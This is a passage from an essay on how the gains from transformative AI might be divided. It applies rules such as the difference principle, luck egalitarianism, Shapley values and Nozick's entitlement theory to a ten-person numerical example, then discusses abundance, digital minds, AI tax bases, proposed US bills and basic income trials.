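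Here well-being is again the logarithm of income. The same row also covers priority with γ = 1 when well-being is proportional to income, because the arithmetic is identical. With γ = 2 the rate would be 48%, and as γ grows further the rate approaches the difference principle's 50%.

Here, strict equality leaves all ten people with less than they would have under the difference principle, and the world as a whole with less than it had before AI. An equal split of the gain is impossible because it would require raising 240 for the nine, and the tax can raise at most 82.

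The difference principle also gives an awkward result in one row. When the rate rises from 41% to 50%, the owner loses 31 and each of the others gains about 0.3. Crisp makes the same point with a case in which the worst-off person is in pain at level 8.9 and a thousand others, at 9.1, are in nearly as much. An absolute rule favors giving the one person a chocolate, which brings her to 9, over raising the thousand to 100. As Inoue and colleagues explain, Rawls's rule differs from priority in giving the worst off absolute precedence rather than extra weight.

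Displaced workers could object too. Under the difference principle each has 17.1, less than the 20 she earned before AI, although the world is richer. What each person receives under the rule does not depend on what she had before. Restoring the old wages would cost 60 of the 82 that the tax can raise, and the remaining 22 would raise each person abroad only to 11.3. If the rule applied only within the owner's country, the workers could each have 23.7 and the people abroad would stay at 4.

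These results depend heavily on how the owner is assumed to respond to the tax. If the owner's income before tax were instead 328 multiplied by the fourth root of (1 − t), it would fall much more slowly as the rate rose. Revenue would then peak at about 175, at a rate of 80%, and fund a floor of 27.5. Two people who both accept the difference principle can therefore disagree about whether the top rate should be 50% or 80%, and only evidence about how people respond to taxes can settle the disagreement.

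### Luck and choice

None of these rules depends on how people came to be rich or poor. Luck egalitarians think this matters, so their procedure has to separate the part of each person's income that comes from luck from the part that comes from choice. Suppose the total is again fixed at 400, that 50 of the owner's income rewards extra work and risks he chose, and that the other nine made choices similar to one another's. The owner keeps the 50. The other 350 is divided equally among all ten people, giving each 35, so he ends up with 85.

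The number 50 is hard to defend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* sorts theories by whether they treat preferences, abilities or holdings of land as morally arbitrary. If talent is luck, some of what looks like a reward for good decisions belongs in the pool. The owner chose to bet on AI, but a person living on 4 a year never had that choice because she had nothing to invest.

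The rule can also be harsh. Suppose a woman trains as a bookkeeper although everyone warns her that AI will soon do the job, and it does. A strict luck egalitarian would leave her to bear the consequences. Elizabeth Anderson made this objection in 1999 with the example of an uninsured, reckless driver whom rescuers would be free to leave by the roadside. Most luck egalitarians respond by adding a minimum for everyone, which they have to borrow from the principle of sufficiency.

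### Desert and the inventors' case

Many people think that those who made AI deserve the gains because they produced them. On this view, each person's share of the gain would match her share of the total contribution. One way to measure a person's contribution is by how much of the gain would disappear without her. Without the owner there is no AI, so his contribution is the whole 200. But if the AI learned from what the six workers wrote, there is no AI without them either, so their joint contribution is also 200, and the contributions add up to twice the gain.

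The mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a way around this in 1953. His method credits each person with what their arrival adds when people join the project one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If the AI needs the owner and the writing of all six workers, each of the seven gets 28.6. If the writing of any single worker would do, the owner gets 171 and each worker gets less than 5. So the division depends on how replaceable each person was, which seems a poor guide to what anyone deserves. The three people abroad get nothing in either case, as would someone too ill ever to contribute.

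The inventors can make a stronger case than this formula reflects, starting with risk. If ten companies each spend 20 on building AI and only one succeeds, that company has to earn 200 before investors as a group have their money back. A tax based only on the winner's costs and earnings leaves out the 180 that the other nine lost.

They can add that most of the value inventors create already goes to other people. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States captured only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mainly through lower prices. If the figure held for AI, every dollar of inventors' profit would come with about 44 dollars of benefit for other people. A tax that discouraged an invention to collect part of that one dollar would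 be a bad bargain for the poor as well as the inventor.

Whether the estimate applies to AI depends on why the share was so low. In Nordhaus's account, innovators captured little of the gains at the start, and competitors soon reduced even that. The same could happen with AI if companies face strong competition, but if the market has room for only one or two sellers, as O'Keefe feared, those sellers could keep much more.

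Nordhaus also counted only part of owners' income, the profits beyond the normal return on investment and risk. The gains from transformative AI could go largely to people who own chips, robots, land and power stations, as ordinary returns on capital that has become very valuable. In the ten-person world, 2.2% of the gain of 200 is 4.4, while the owner is 260 better off. To defend the other 255.6, the owner needs an argument for the returns to capital as such, because the small share that inventors usually keep does not justify it. The incomes in the table already account for cheaper goods, so the other nine have not received the large consumer benefit that the inventors' argument relies on.

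The concern about incentives remains. Innovators have kept only a small share of the gains in the past, which is a good reason to be careful about taxing research and new companies, where a small loss of profit could deprive everyone else of large benefits. It is a weak reason not to tax the income from existing machines.

### Entitlement

Nozick rejected the idea of choosing a division. Under his entitlement theory, a person owns something justly if she fairly acquired it when no one owned it, or received it through a voluntary transfer from someone who owned it justly. A further principle corrects past violations. Applying the theory requires a complete history of the holdings, and the just division is whatever that history produced once any violations are corrected. If the owner built his AI with materials he bought honestly and sold its services to willing customers, then 328, 10 and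 4 is a just division, as almost any other division reached that way would be.

Nozick's best-known argument starts from any division the reader chooses, such as equal shares. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his home games. Over the season, a million people willingly pay to see him play, and he receives $250,000. Nozick argued that if people were entitled to their original shares, they were entitled to spend them on basketball, and nobody else has lost anything. A government that wants to keep the original pattern has to keep interfering with what people freely do.

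Defenders of the other rules can reply that the original shares may come with conditions. Under the difference principle, income is subject to tax from the start, so a fan who gives Chamberlain a quarter cannot exempt it from that tax. Taxing a fixed part of his earnings also doesn't require anyone to stop him from playing or his fans from paying. The Chamberlain argument shows that voluntary exchange will upset any exact pattern, which is a serious problem for strict equality but a much smaller one for a floor.

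The case also differs from AI because Chamberlain's fans chose to pay, whereas the six workers did not choose to lose half their income. The owner's customers did not need the workers' consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, however, Nozick denied that being undercut gives a seller any claim. He adapted the Lockean proviso from John Locke, under which nobody may acquire an unowned thing if doing so worsens the position of people who can no longer use it. He expressly excluded the case of a person who takes materials, makes something that another is already selling, and competes with her. The owner's AI likewise competes with the labour that workers sell.

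The proviso limits property rights. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and the same limit applies to an owner whose water hole is the only one to survive a drought. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because others can still get the chemicals and are no worse off than if he had never lived. An AI developer would say that he resembles the researcher.

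But Nozick also accepted that someone else would usually have made the same discovery later. He therefore favoured limiting patents to roughly the time an independent discovery would have taken, and thought that independent inventors should be free to use their own work. This weakens the claim of a company whose rivals are close behind. If another developer would have built the same AI six months later, the first one brought the world's gain of 200 a year forward by half a year, which is a one-time benefit of 100 and far less than 260 every year.

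Nozick did not expect the proviso to matter much in practice. He believed that a free market would never violate it, because the price of what remains of a scarce resource rises as someone buys it up. He also measured harm against a very low baseline, closer to life without private property than to last year's wages. Transformative AI gives some reason to doubt this confidence, since people who can no longer sell their labour have little to offer when data centres bid up the price of land and energy. Even then, the remedy is small. If rising land prices pushed a person abroad from 4 to 3, and she could have had 4 if the land were still free for anyone to use, the proviso would entitle her to 1.

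Correcting past injustice could require far more. Few people can trace their property back through a history free of injustice, and an owner who had trained his AI on stolen books would owe something to their writers. Nozick admitted he had no detailed theory of how to put such wrongs right. He suggested, as a rough rule of thumb, that a society might have to arrange itself to make its worst-off group as well off as possible, which would be very close to the difference principle, at least for a time.

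## How very large gains change the question

Rules for dividing income matter because some people have to go without what others receive. If AI made the world rich enough, that might stop being true, and on one old view, rules of justice would then be unnecessary.

### Justice and scarcity

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined that nature gave everyone all they could want without any work. He argued that nobody would then have thought of property, because anyone who lost something could take another just as good. People already treat air as something nobody needs to own. Justice would be useless in such a world, and Hume thought its usefulness was the only reason to have it. The rules of property also lapse in extreme need. After a shipwreck, for example, people may grab whatever will save them without asking who owns it.

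Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), built on Hume's account and called the conditions between these extremes the circumstances of justice. People live side by side and are similar enough in strength that none can dominate the rest. They have different plans and make conflicting claims on moderately scarce resources, so cooperation is worthwhile but yields too little to meet everyone's demands. Without these circumstances there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be none for courage if no one ever faced injury or death.

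A rich world can still be in the circumstances of justice. In Hume's story, each individual has more than enough, which a high average doesn't guarantee. After AI, the average income in the ten-person world is 40, but three people still live on 4. Abundance can also be partial. Kop (2022), in *Abundance and Equality*, expects technology to end scarcity in more and more areas, though not everywhere or for everybody, and proposes guaranteeing everyone a sufficient level of basic goods that depends on how far technology has advanced. Abundance can also end, and *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* points out that fresh air and clean water raised no question of fair distribution before the industrial revolution.

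AI could also upset the other circumstance, rough equality of power. Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist them. He thought people would owe these creatures kindness but not justice, and that the creatures could own things only with human permission. If machines did all the work and guarded the owner's property, the other nine people couldn't strike or rebel, and on Hume's view they would have a claim only to the owner's compassion.

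Few people would accept that conclusion. Hume observed that Europeans had imagined themselves in this position towards the peoples they conquered, and had abandoned justice and even humanity. Rawls denied that giving people whatever they can gain through their power to threaten others is a conception of justice. Estlund's *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?* (2016) distinguishes the conditions in which people need norms of justice from the conditions in which those norms emerge. Equal power may explain why people first agree to rules of justice, but the weak need those rules most when power is unequal.

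### Moving a small part of a huge surplus

Abundance does make generosity easier. Suppose again that a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their income, so each doubling of income adds about 0.69 to welfare. The curve is an assumption, though Hume wrote that when we depart from equality, we "rob the poor of more satisfaction than we add to the rich".

If the owner gives away a fraction f of his income, he loses −ln(1 − f), which is about 0.01 when f is 1%, however rich he is. If his income is Y and the other nine people split the money equally, someone who had y gains ln(1 + fY/(9y)), which rises as the owner gets richer. The table shows the gains and losses when he gives away 1% and the others start with incomes of 10 or 4.

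| Owner's income | Each of the nine receives | Owner's loss of welfare | Each worker's gain | Gain of each person abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 328 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 20,000 | 22 | 0.01 | 1.17 | 1.88 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,222 | 0.01 | 5.41 | 6.32 |

In the first row, the nine together gain about 47 times what the owner loses, and in the second, about 1,260 times. Incentives hardly change this, because even if a 1% tax also shrank the owner's income by 1%, his loss would only double to 0.02.

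Much of the disagreement between principles therefore stops mattering in practice, at least at first. The floor of 15 costs 63, only about 0.3% of an income of 20,000. Sufficiency, priority and the difference principle all support paying it, and someone who worries about discouraging investment has little reason to object. Supporters of these principles would still disagree about the other 99.7%. A libertarian who thinks all such taxes violate rights would object to the first 0.3% as well.

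Hume still opposed equal division, partly because he thought suppressing differences in skill and effort would make everybody poor. That argument is weaker if machines do the work. He also warned that a government powerful enough to find and correct every inequality would soon become a tyranny, and AI does not remove that danger.

### Universal benefit, magnanimity and continuity

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how AI far beyond human ability should change people's views about policy, whatever those views are now. A socialist and a conservative start from different places, but both may have reason to move in the same direction. Bostrom and his coauthors propose three criteria for the division of wealth and power.

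The first, universal benefit, requires that everyone alive during the transition to such AI get some share. The argument is that people should be compensated for risk. Even a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears part of the danger, so she should receive part of the benefit if things go well.

The second is "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. When a tiny fraction of resources can achieve something good that people oppose only because of its cost, somebody should make sure it happens. Suppose a state is so rich that 0.1% of its output would give everyone in the world an excellent life. Whether it gives 0.1% or 10% then matters much less than whether it gives anything. Today, raising the average level of generosity may be more important, but in a very rich world the priority is to make sure that generosity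 doesn't fall to zero.

Bostrom and colleagues give several reasons for this. Many people have modest aims that they now set aside only because they lack the money, so they would prefer such a future. Someone unsure which moral views are true can give each of them due weight while giving up almost nothing. And anyone who feels any duty of charity has reason to ensure that the future contains at least a little charity.

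They also calculate that paying everyone $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output would take an economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace it would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, thinks that machines with human-level intelligence could cut the doubling time to a year or even a month. If he is wrong, an income floor that high will cost far more than 5% of world output for a long time, and the hard choices between principles will remain.

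The third criterion, continuity, means avoiding unnecessary concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power. Reshuffling here means that a person's position afterwards has little to do with their position before. Continuity also means keeping enough order that people can make agreements now and rely on them later.

Part of the argument is about insurance. Nobody knows for certain who will build the most advanced AI, so a version of Rawls's veil of ignorance already exists. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of winning, and that the winner will have an income of 400 and the loser 4. With logarithmic welfare, this gamble is worth the same to each country as a guaranteed income of 40. If they agree beforehand that the winner will give the loser a quarter of its income, the gamble is worth about 177 to each.

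The agreement has to be made before the result is known, and it appeals only to those with a real chance of winning. A poor country without an AI industry has nothing to offer in return. Continuity also protects people in proportion to what they already have, so it does little for a woman with an income of 4. Randomly reshuffling incomes would even raise her expected income, although people who want to help the poor usually want to reduce inequality rather than have a few poor people change places with the rich.

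### Aims that can be satisfied and aims that cannot

Magnanimity works only for what Bostrom and colleagues call resource-satiable values, aims that a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely. Vaccinating every child is one such aim, but having as many happy lives as possible is not, because more resources could always support more lives.

These two can reach a good bargain. If vaccination takes 0.1% of resources, the other person keeps 99.9% and achieves almost everything he could have alone. Two people whose aims can always use more resources can at least split them, though each gives up a large part of what he wanted. Two people who each want to be the richest in the world cannot both succeed, however much there is to divide.

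Growth can also lead people to act on weak concerns. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mainly about giving people cheap meat and only slightly about animals. While her country is poor, she allows factory farming. Once it is rich enough, she restricts it, even though her concern for animals is still slight. Growth has this effect because the two aims conflict only over money. If people object to an aim in itself, as many object to another religion's laws, growth won't settle the dispute.

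### What stays scarce

Land is the most familiar example. More output does not create more building plots by the sea or in the middle of a city. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, uses a theoretical model to ask whether cheap AI-made goods would make land and other fixed goods more expensive. In the simplest version, total rent is whatever remains of people's basic resources after they pay for automated goods:

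rent = M − qX

Here M stands for those resources, q for the price of automated goods and X for the quantity people buy. Suppose M is 100 and people spend 60 on automated goods, so rent is 40. If the price falls by 90% and people buy twice as much, they spend only 12, and rent rises to 88. If they buy ten times as much, they still spend 60 and rent does not change. If they buy even more, rent falls. So AI raises rents only if people spend less in total on automated goods.

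In the same version of the model, the share of land a person ends up using is the average of his share of land ownership and his share of all other purchasing power. Suppose the owner has 19,800 after giving up 1% of his 20,000, and the poorest-first rule brings the other nine to about 30 each. He then has 98.6% of the purchasing power. If he also owns all the land, the nine together use less than 1% of it, although each has more income than a worker had before AI. If all ten own equal plots, the nine use about 46% of the land, and the owner pays them rent for the rest of their plots.

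Status is inherently scarce because one person can rise in rank only if somebody else falls. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call the pleasure people take in relative status or in power over others "structurally scarce".

Political power is more important than income, and unlike income it cannot grow for everyone at once, since doubling everyone's votes leaves each person with the same influence. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is a good argument for spreading power widely, but it will not persuade the few who want to rule.

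Suppose the owner pays each of the other nine people 1,000 a year, but he alone controls the police and the machines and can stop the payments whenever he likes. A rule based only on incomes would rank this world far above the one before AI. But like Hume's weak creatures, the nine keep what they have only by permission. The arrangement is unjust under Rawls's full theory, which puts equal liberties first, but not under the difference principle applied to income alone.

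Influence over the long-term future could be the largest prize. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that spacecraft could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, which is more than a hundred million for every person alive. Nobody needs that many to live well, so dividing them means deciding whose values will shape what happens there. If one company or government gained a decisive lead in AI, it could make that decision alone, and a generous income for everybody else would not make up for having no say.

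### Future people

Future people do not fit the circumstances of justice well, because people alive now can ruin their prospects, but future people can do nothing to them in return. In *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice*, Brandstedt (2015) examines the worry that this makes justice between generations meaningless, and accepts that what justice requires depends on context. Rawls suggested thinking of the people behind the veil of ignorance as heads of families who care about their descendants. Alternatively, they could be required to choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. The second version is more useful for questions about AI, because under it a generation would act unjustly if it gave all the land and stars to whoever happened to be ahead.

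Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable stars could support around 10³⁵ human lives. How many people will actually live depends on choices people make now, so nobody can divide resources equally among future people without first deciding how many of them there should be.

### Minds that can be copied

AI systems might themselves have claims. Philosophers disagree about whether a system would have to be able to feel to have them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of a good life would be enough without feeling. They do not think current systems have these capacities. Since 2022, a dozen American states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance.

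Shulman and Bostrom call a being that gets far more well-being from each unit of resources than a human can a "super-beneficiary." Nozick imagined such a being, the "utility monster," as an objection to utilitarianism, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could eventually build one. A digital mind might need only a little electricity, live thousands of years of experience in one calendar year, or feel pleasures that no human brain can produce. It could also be copied in moments. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this account conflates one mind whose claim outweighs a human's with many minds that outweigh humans only collectively. The distinction matters because copying creates a problem even if no single mind has a stronger claim than a person.

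Under equal shares, dividing 400 among ten people gives each of them 40. If somebody then makes 990 digital minds with equal claims, each of the 1,000 claimants gets 0.4. A digital mind that costs 0.01 a year to run is rich on that amount, but a human who needs 6 for a decent minimum starves. If the maker also controls what the digital minds spend, he has captured 99% of the fund. Paying according to need would not rescue the humans, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

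Maximizing total welfare leads to an even worse result. Suppose each digital mind has a life as good as that of a human with 40. The 400 can support ten such humans or 40,000 such minds, and keeping a single human alive on 6 means 600 fewer minds. The total is greatest when no humans are left. Diminishing returns, which meant that helping the poor took so little money, no longer protect anyone, because the next unit of money can always create a new life instead of improving an existing one.

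One response is never to create such minds. If morality is about making existing people happy rather than creating more happy people, we have no duty to create these minds, and we have a reason not to if they would harm those already alive. But a strict version of this view also implies that nobody has a reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born. The view also doesn't help us decide what to do once such minds exist.

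Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Measured by total welfare, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the minds everything. They think ordinary humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, because the economy would be so large. If output grew a million times, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what the whole world produces now. The bargain depends on most human aims being ones that can be satisfied with limited resources, and on the minds continuing to honour it when they vastly outnumber humans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that artificial persons would need human cooperation at all, in which case humans could end up in the position of the weak creatures in Hume's example.

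Votes are harder to share out, since 0.01% of the votes would not give humans the power to protect their 0.01% of the resources. Bostrom and colleagues think a democracy must either deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let political power go to whoever can pay for the most copies. They mention a rule that anyone who makes a copy must split their vote with it. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by asking what people would accept if humans could duplicate themselves at will, and they expect voters would soon change the constitution.

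The same rule could apply to income. A person who made 99 copies of herself would share her 40 with them, leaving 0.4 for each, and the other nine people would each keep 40. This would remove the reward for copying and protect everyone who does not copy. But a mind's share would depend on how rich its maker was and how many copies the maker made, and the mind had no control over either. Bostrom and colleagues suggest requiring makers to set aside enough money for each new mind to live well. That would prevent destitution, but the descendants and copies of today's owners would still start far ahead of everyone else's.

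## Taxes on AI and cash payments

Every rule for dividing the gains needs a source of money, and today that source is mostly work. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, puts the part of American federal revenue that comes from taxes on labour at about three-quarters. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output:

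L / (1 + εL)

L is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their after-tax pay. With ε at 0.5, the maximum revenue in the owner's country falls from 48% of output before AI to 14% afterwards. To replace the lost revenue, a government has to tax something that still earns income once machines do the work.

### Who earns the income

Growiec and colleagues compare the main policies with a single model. Production needs physical capital, which includes buildings, machines, chips and robots, and it needs cognitive work to direct them. People and AI software can both do the cognitive work:

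Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, A)

Y is output, K is physical capital, and S is all cognitive work, of which people do H and AI software does A. Capital and cognitive work are complements, since a robot and its instructions make nothing without each other. Under the model's assumptions, an input's pay roughly follows what it adds to output, so an input earns a large share when it is scarce and hard to replace.

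The outcome then depends on whether people and AI are complements as well. In the formula that Growiec and colleagues use as an example, AI's share of the income from cognitive work is

(1 − β)A^ω / (βH^ω + (1 − β)A^ω)

where β is the weight on human work and ω measures how easily AI can replace it. Let β be one half, start with equal amounts of human and AI work, and multiply the AI by 100. If ω is −1, the two are complements, and AI's share falls from 50% to 1%. If ω is 1, AI is a perfect replacement, and its share rises to 99%.

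AI's share falls when it is only a tool. An architect with a hundred design programs gets little more done than one with ten, so the programs become cheap and the architect remains scarce. Owners of AI do well for a while, but in the long run almost all income goes to physical capital and people, and inequality drops back towards its old level. (Growiec and colleagues write that AI becomes tiny relative to all cognitive work in this case. In their own formula it becomes very large, and its income share shrinks because the extra AI is worth so little. The conclusion survives the slip.)

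Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone while others still need a person. Workers and spending shift to the human tasks because AI makes everything else cheap. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it is one reason nursing has become expensive compared with televisions. Labour's long-run share of income ends up the same as when AI is a tool, though owners of AI may do well for much longer before that happens. This holds only if the remaining tasks are essential and displaced workers can do them, and a bookkeeper can't become a surgeon just because surgery pays well. Growiec and colleagues expect wages to rise in jobs AI cannot do and to fall to the cost of running the machine in jobs it can, so labour as a whole could keep its share while many workers lose income.

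Full automation is the case where AI can replace people in every essential task. The table shows an example with equal weights and ω = 1, in which only the amount of AI changes.

| Amount of AI | Share of physical capital | Share of human work | Share of AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 59% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 85% | 1% | 14% |
| 100 | 98% | 0% | 2% |

Human work loses nearly all its share of income. Software's share rises at first, then falls as chips and robots become the bottleneck. Growiec and colleagues base their policy advice on this shift from software to hardware, which is the weakest step in the model. In the table, AI grows a thousandfold while the stock of machines stays the same. If machines grew as fast as cognitive work, physical capital would keep its 50% and AI software would end up with nearly all of the other half. Elsewhere, they assume that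 the two grow at the same rate in the long run, which contradicts physical capital's share rising to 100%. Their result requires software to keep growing faster than hardware. That may well happen, since anyone can copy software in moments while a chip factory takes years to build, but it is an extra assumption. The result also requires competition, because a company with the only good model could charge far more than the model costs to run.

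Workers' share of income can fall without their wages falling. If machines keep pace with cognitive work in the same illustration, people's total pay stays the same while output grows about fiftyfold. The halved wages in the ten-person world are one possible result of full automation, so a government that wants to help workers would need to track their pay as well as their share of income.

### Paying everyone the same amount

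A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues argue that on its own it does not change inequality, because adding the same sum to every income leaves the gaps between people unchanged. But their measure of inequality divides each income by the average, and by that measure an equal payment reduces inequality. Adding 10 to incomes of 328 and 10 cuts the ratio between them from about 33 to 17. Their practical point still holds, because somebody has to fund the payments.

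Suppose the government in the owner's country takes 25% of his 328 and divides the 82 equally among its seven nationals, so that each gets 11.7. Each worker then goes from 10 to 21.7, a little more than they earned before AI. The owner ends up with 257.7, nearly four times what he had before AI. The three people abroad still have 4.

If the government instead raised the 82 with a flat tax on all income in the country, the rate would be 21% and each worker would have 19.6, slightly less than before AI. A tax on wages alone could not raise 82, since wages total only 60. Whether the payment restores the workers' old income, or can be made at all, therefore depends on the tax that funds it. The result also depends on how the owner responds. If his income shrank with the tax rate as in the earlier example of incentive costs, the 25% tax would raise 61.5 and leave each worker with 18.8.

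A payment fixed in money also loses importance as the economy grows. If the owner's income doubled and the payment stayed at 11.7, he would be paying an effective rate of 12.5%. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to tie the payment to capital income, so that it would double too. They expect owners to lobby against this. (Universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in the machines themselves, grows with the capital automatically.)

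### What to tax

| Tax base | Under full automation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Grows towards all income | Owners can move capital or profits abroad |
| Compute (chips and data centres) | Grows if hardware is the bottleneck | Discourages building more of it |
| Robots | Grows if hardware is the bottleneck | Hard to define |
| Tokens | Shrinks if software becomes cheap | Raises costs for firms that use AI |
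| Land | Uncertain | Small today, and hard to value apart from buildings |
| Consumption | Grows only if people spend the gains | Misses income that owners keep reinvesting |

A token is a small piece of text that an AI model reads or writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could at first reduce inequality more than a tax on capital, because fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general, but that this effect would later disappear as software's share of income shrank. Their model taxes only the income from software, though, while the price of a token also covers chips and electricity. A tax on that price would therefore keep more of its base than the model implies. A larger gap in the tax could open if a company ran its own model on its own robots, because it would sell no tokens to tax.

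A tax on capital avoids that gap, but owners can move capital abroad. In the ten-person world, the payment has to be at least 10 to bring workers back to their old income, so the tax has to raise 70. If the owner moved more than about 15% of his taxable income abroad, the 25% tax would no longer raise that much. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that AI is harder to tax than physical machines because it is intangible, mobile and embedded in many services. Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens and creative accounting unless governments cooperate.

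They also discuss a plan by Larsen and colleagues to cap the production of chips and robots. Companies would bid for permits to build them, and the state would pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". This would work much like a capital tax, but owners would find it harder to avoid because they pay before they build. The plan requires countries to agree on the cap and monitor the zones where the machines operate.

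Land cannot move, and taxing it does not reduce the supply, but the tax base is small. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of all income and that this share has been fairly flat. If that were also true in the owner's country, even a 100% tax would raise at most 19, or 2.8 for each national. Energy is easier to tax than robots because meters already measure it, and an energy tax could also reduce pollution.

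Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax consumption first, because a steady consumption tax does not make saving less attractive. Someone with 100 can spend it now or invest it at 5%. If a tax adds 25% to all prices, she can buy goods worth 80 today or 84 next year, so waiting still earns her 5%. A 25% tax on her investment income would cut that return to 3.75%. A consumption tax also reaches wealth that people already have, because it reduces what that wealth can buy.

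A consumption tax helps workers less when the rich spend little of their income. Suppose the owner spends 100 a year and reinvests the rest, while the workers spend everything. To raise 82, the tax has to take about 36% of all spending by the seven nationals. Each worker again has 21.7, but the tax takes 7.7, leaving her 14 for goods. Korinek and Lockwood would reply that the owner pays the rest when he eventually spends his savings. But that does little to help people who need the money now, and he may never spend those savings.

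Korinek and Lockwood accept that the approach fails if AI systems, or owners who already have everything they want, keep reinvesting most of the output. Governments would then have to tax the capital itself. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% of the capital each year. If the capital would otherwise grow by 20% a year, the tax takes roughly a quarter of the growth. With a different assumption about how people value future consumption, the best rate is about 11%. Both figures assume that the AI systems pay the tax they owe.

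Before that stage, they would tax AI services only when households buy them and exempt businesses, as a value-added tax does. Taxing chips, robots or a firm's use of AI pushes companies towards less productive methods. But the exemption would also cover businesses that use AI to replace workers. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have argued that taxing machines that replace labour can be worthwhile because it steers inventors towards tools that help workers. They think this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

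Taxing only economic rent, the part of a return beyond what was needed to attract the investment, also avoids discouraging investment. If the owner gains an extra 260 a year from his AI but would have built it for an extra 60, the other 200 is rent, and a tax could take it without changing his decision. But after an investment has succeeded, it is hard to tell rent from a reward for risk.

AI may also affect different groups of workers in opposite ways. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), by the three economists behind the automation model, finds that the best policy taxes traditional capital and subsidises AI. In the paper's model, AI raises manual wages relative to cognitive wages, which narrows a gap the government would otherwise have to narrow with taxes. The economists think the advice could reverse once cognitive workers become the disadvantaged group.

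### Taxes before Congress

In August 2026, US Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment above that level. A company that used a model anyone can download and run would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The money would fund jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care, rather than a basic income.

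A tax on revenue would reach AI companies that currently have no profits to tax. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, he responded to economists who would rather raise taxes on corporate profits. He said that profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a tax on AI use grows with the unemployment it is meant to relieve.

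The starting rates are low. Even if all of the owner's 328 counted as AI revenue, a 3% tax would raise less than 10, or about 1.6 for each worker. The larger problem is that rate increases depend on unemployment. The six workers in the ten-person world still have jobs, at half their old pay, so unemployment is zero and the rate would never rise. Growiec and colleagues note that automation may not cause much unemployment if people are willing to work for very low wages. Unemployment figures also exclude people who have given up looking for work.

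Defining what to tax is also difficult. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Casar's bill takes the higher of two amounts so that companies cannot escape the tax by redefining a token. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September, would pay for a workers' fund partly by putting a price on "computational processing". Leahey (2026) criticised it for defining a unit of processing as 10 kilobytes of data. A file's size is a poor measure of how much computing somebody did with it, and an even poorer measure of whether anyone lost a job.

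### What cash trials can show

The largest basic income trial is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly has given money to about 23,000 people. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee et al., 2023) compared 195 villages that received cash with 100 that did not. In some villages, every adult was promised about $0.75 a day for 12 years. In others, adults received the daily payments for only two years, or a lump sum of about the two-year total. After about two years, recipients were not working less overall. Many had moved from wage jobs to running their own businesses, especially where they had received a lump sum or expected 12 years of payments.

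Vivalt and colleagues (2024) randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Their paper, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were somewhat less likely to have a job. In a much smaller German trial, Bernhard and colleagues (2025) gave just over a hundred people €1,200 a month for three years. Their paper, *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, found no effect on whether recipients worked.

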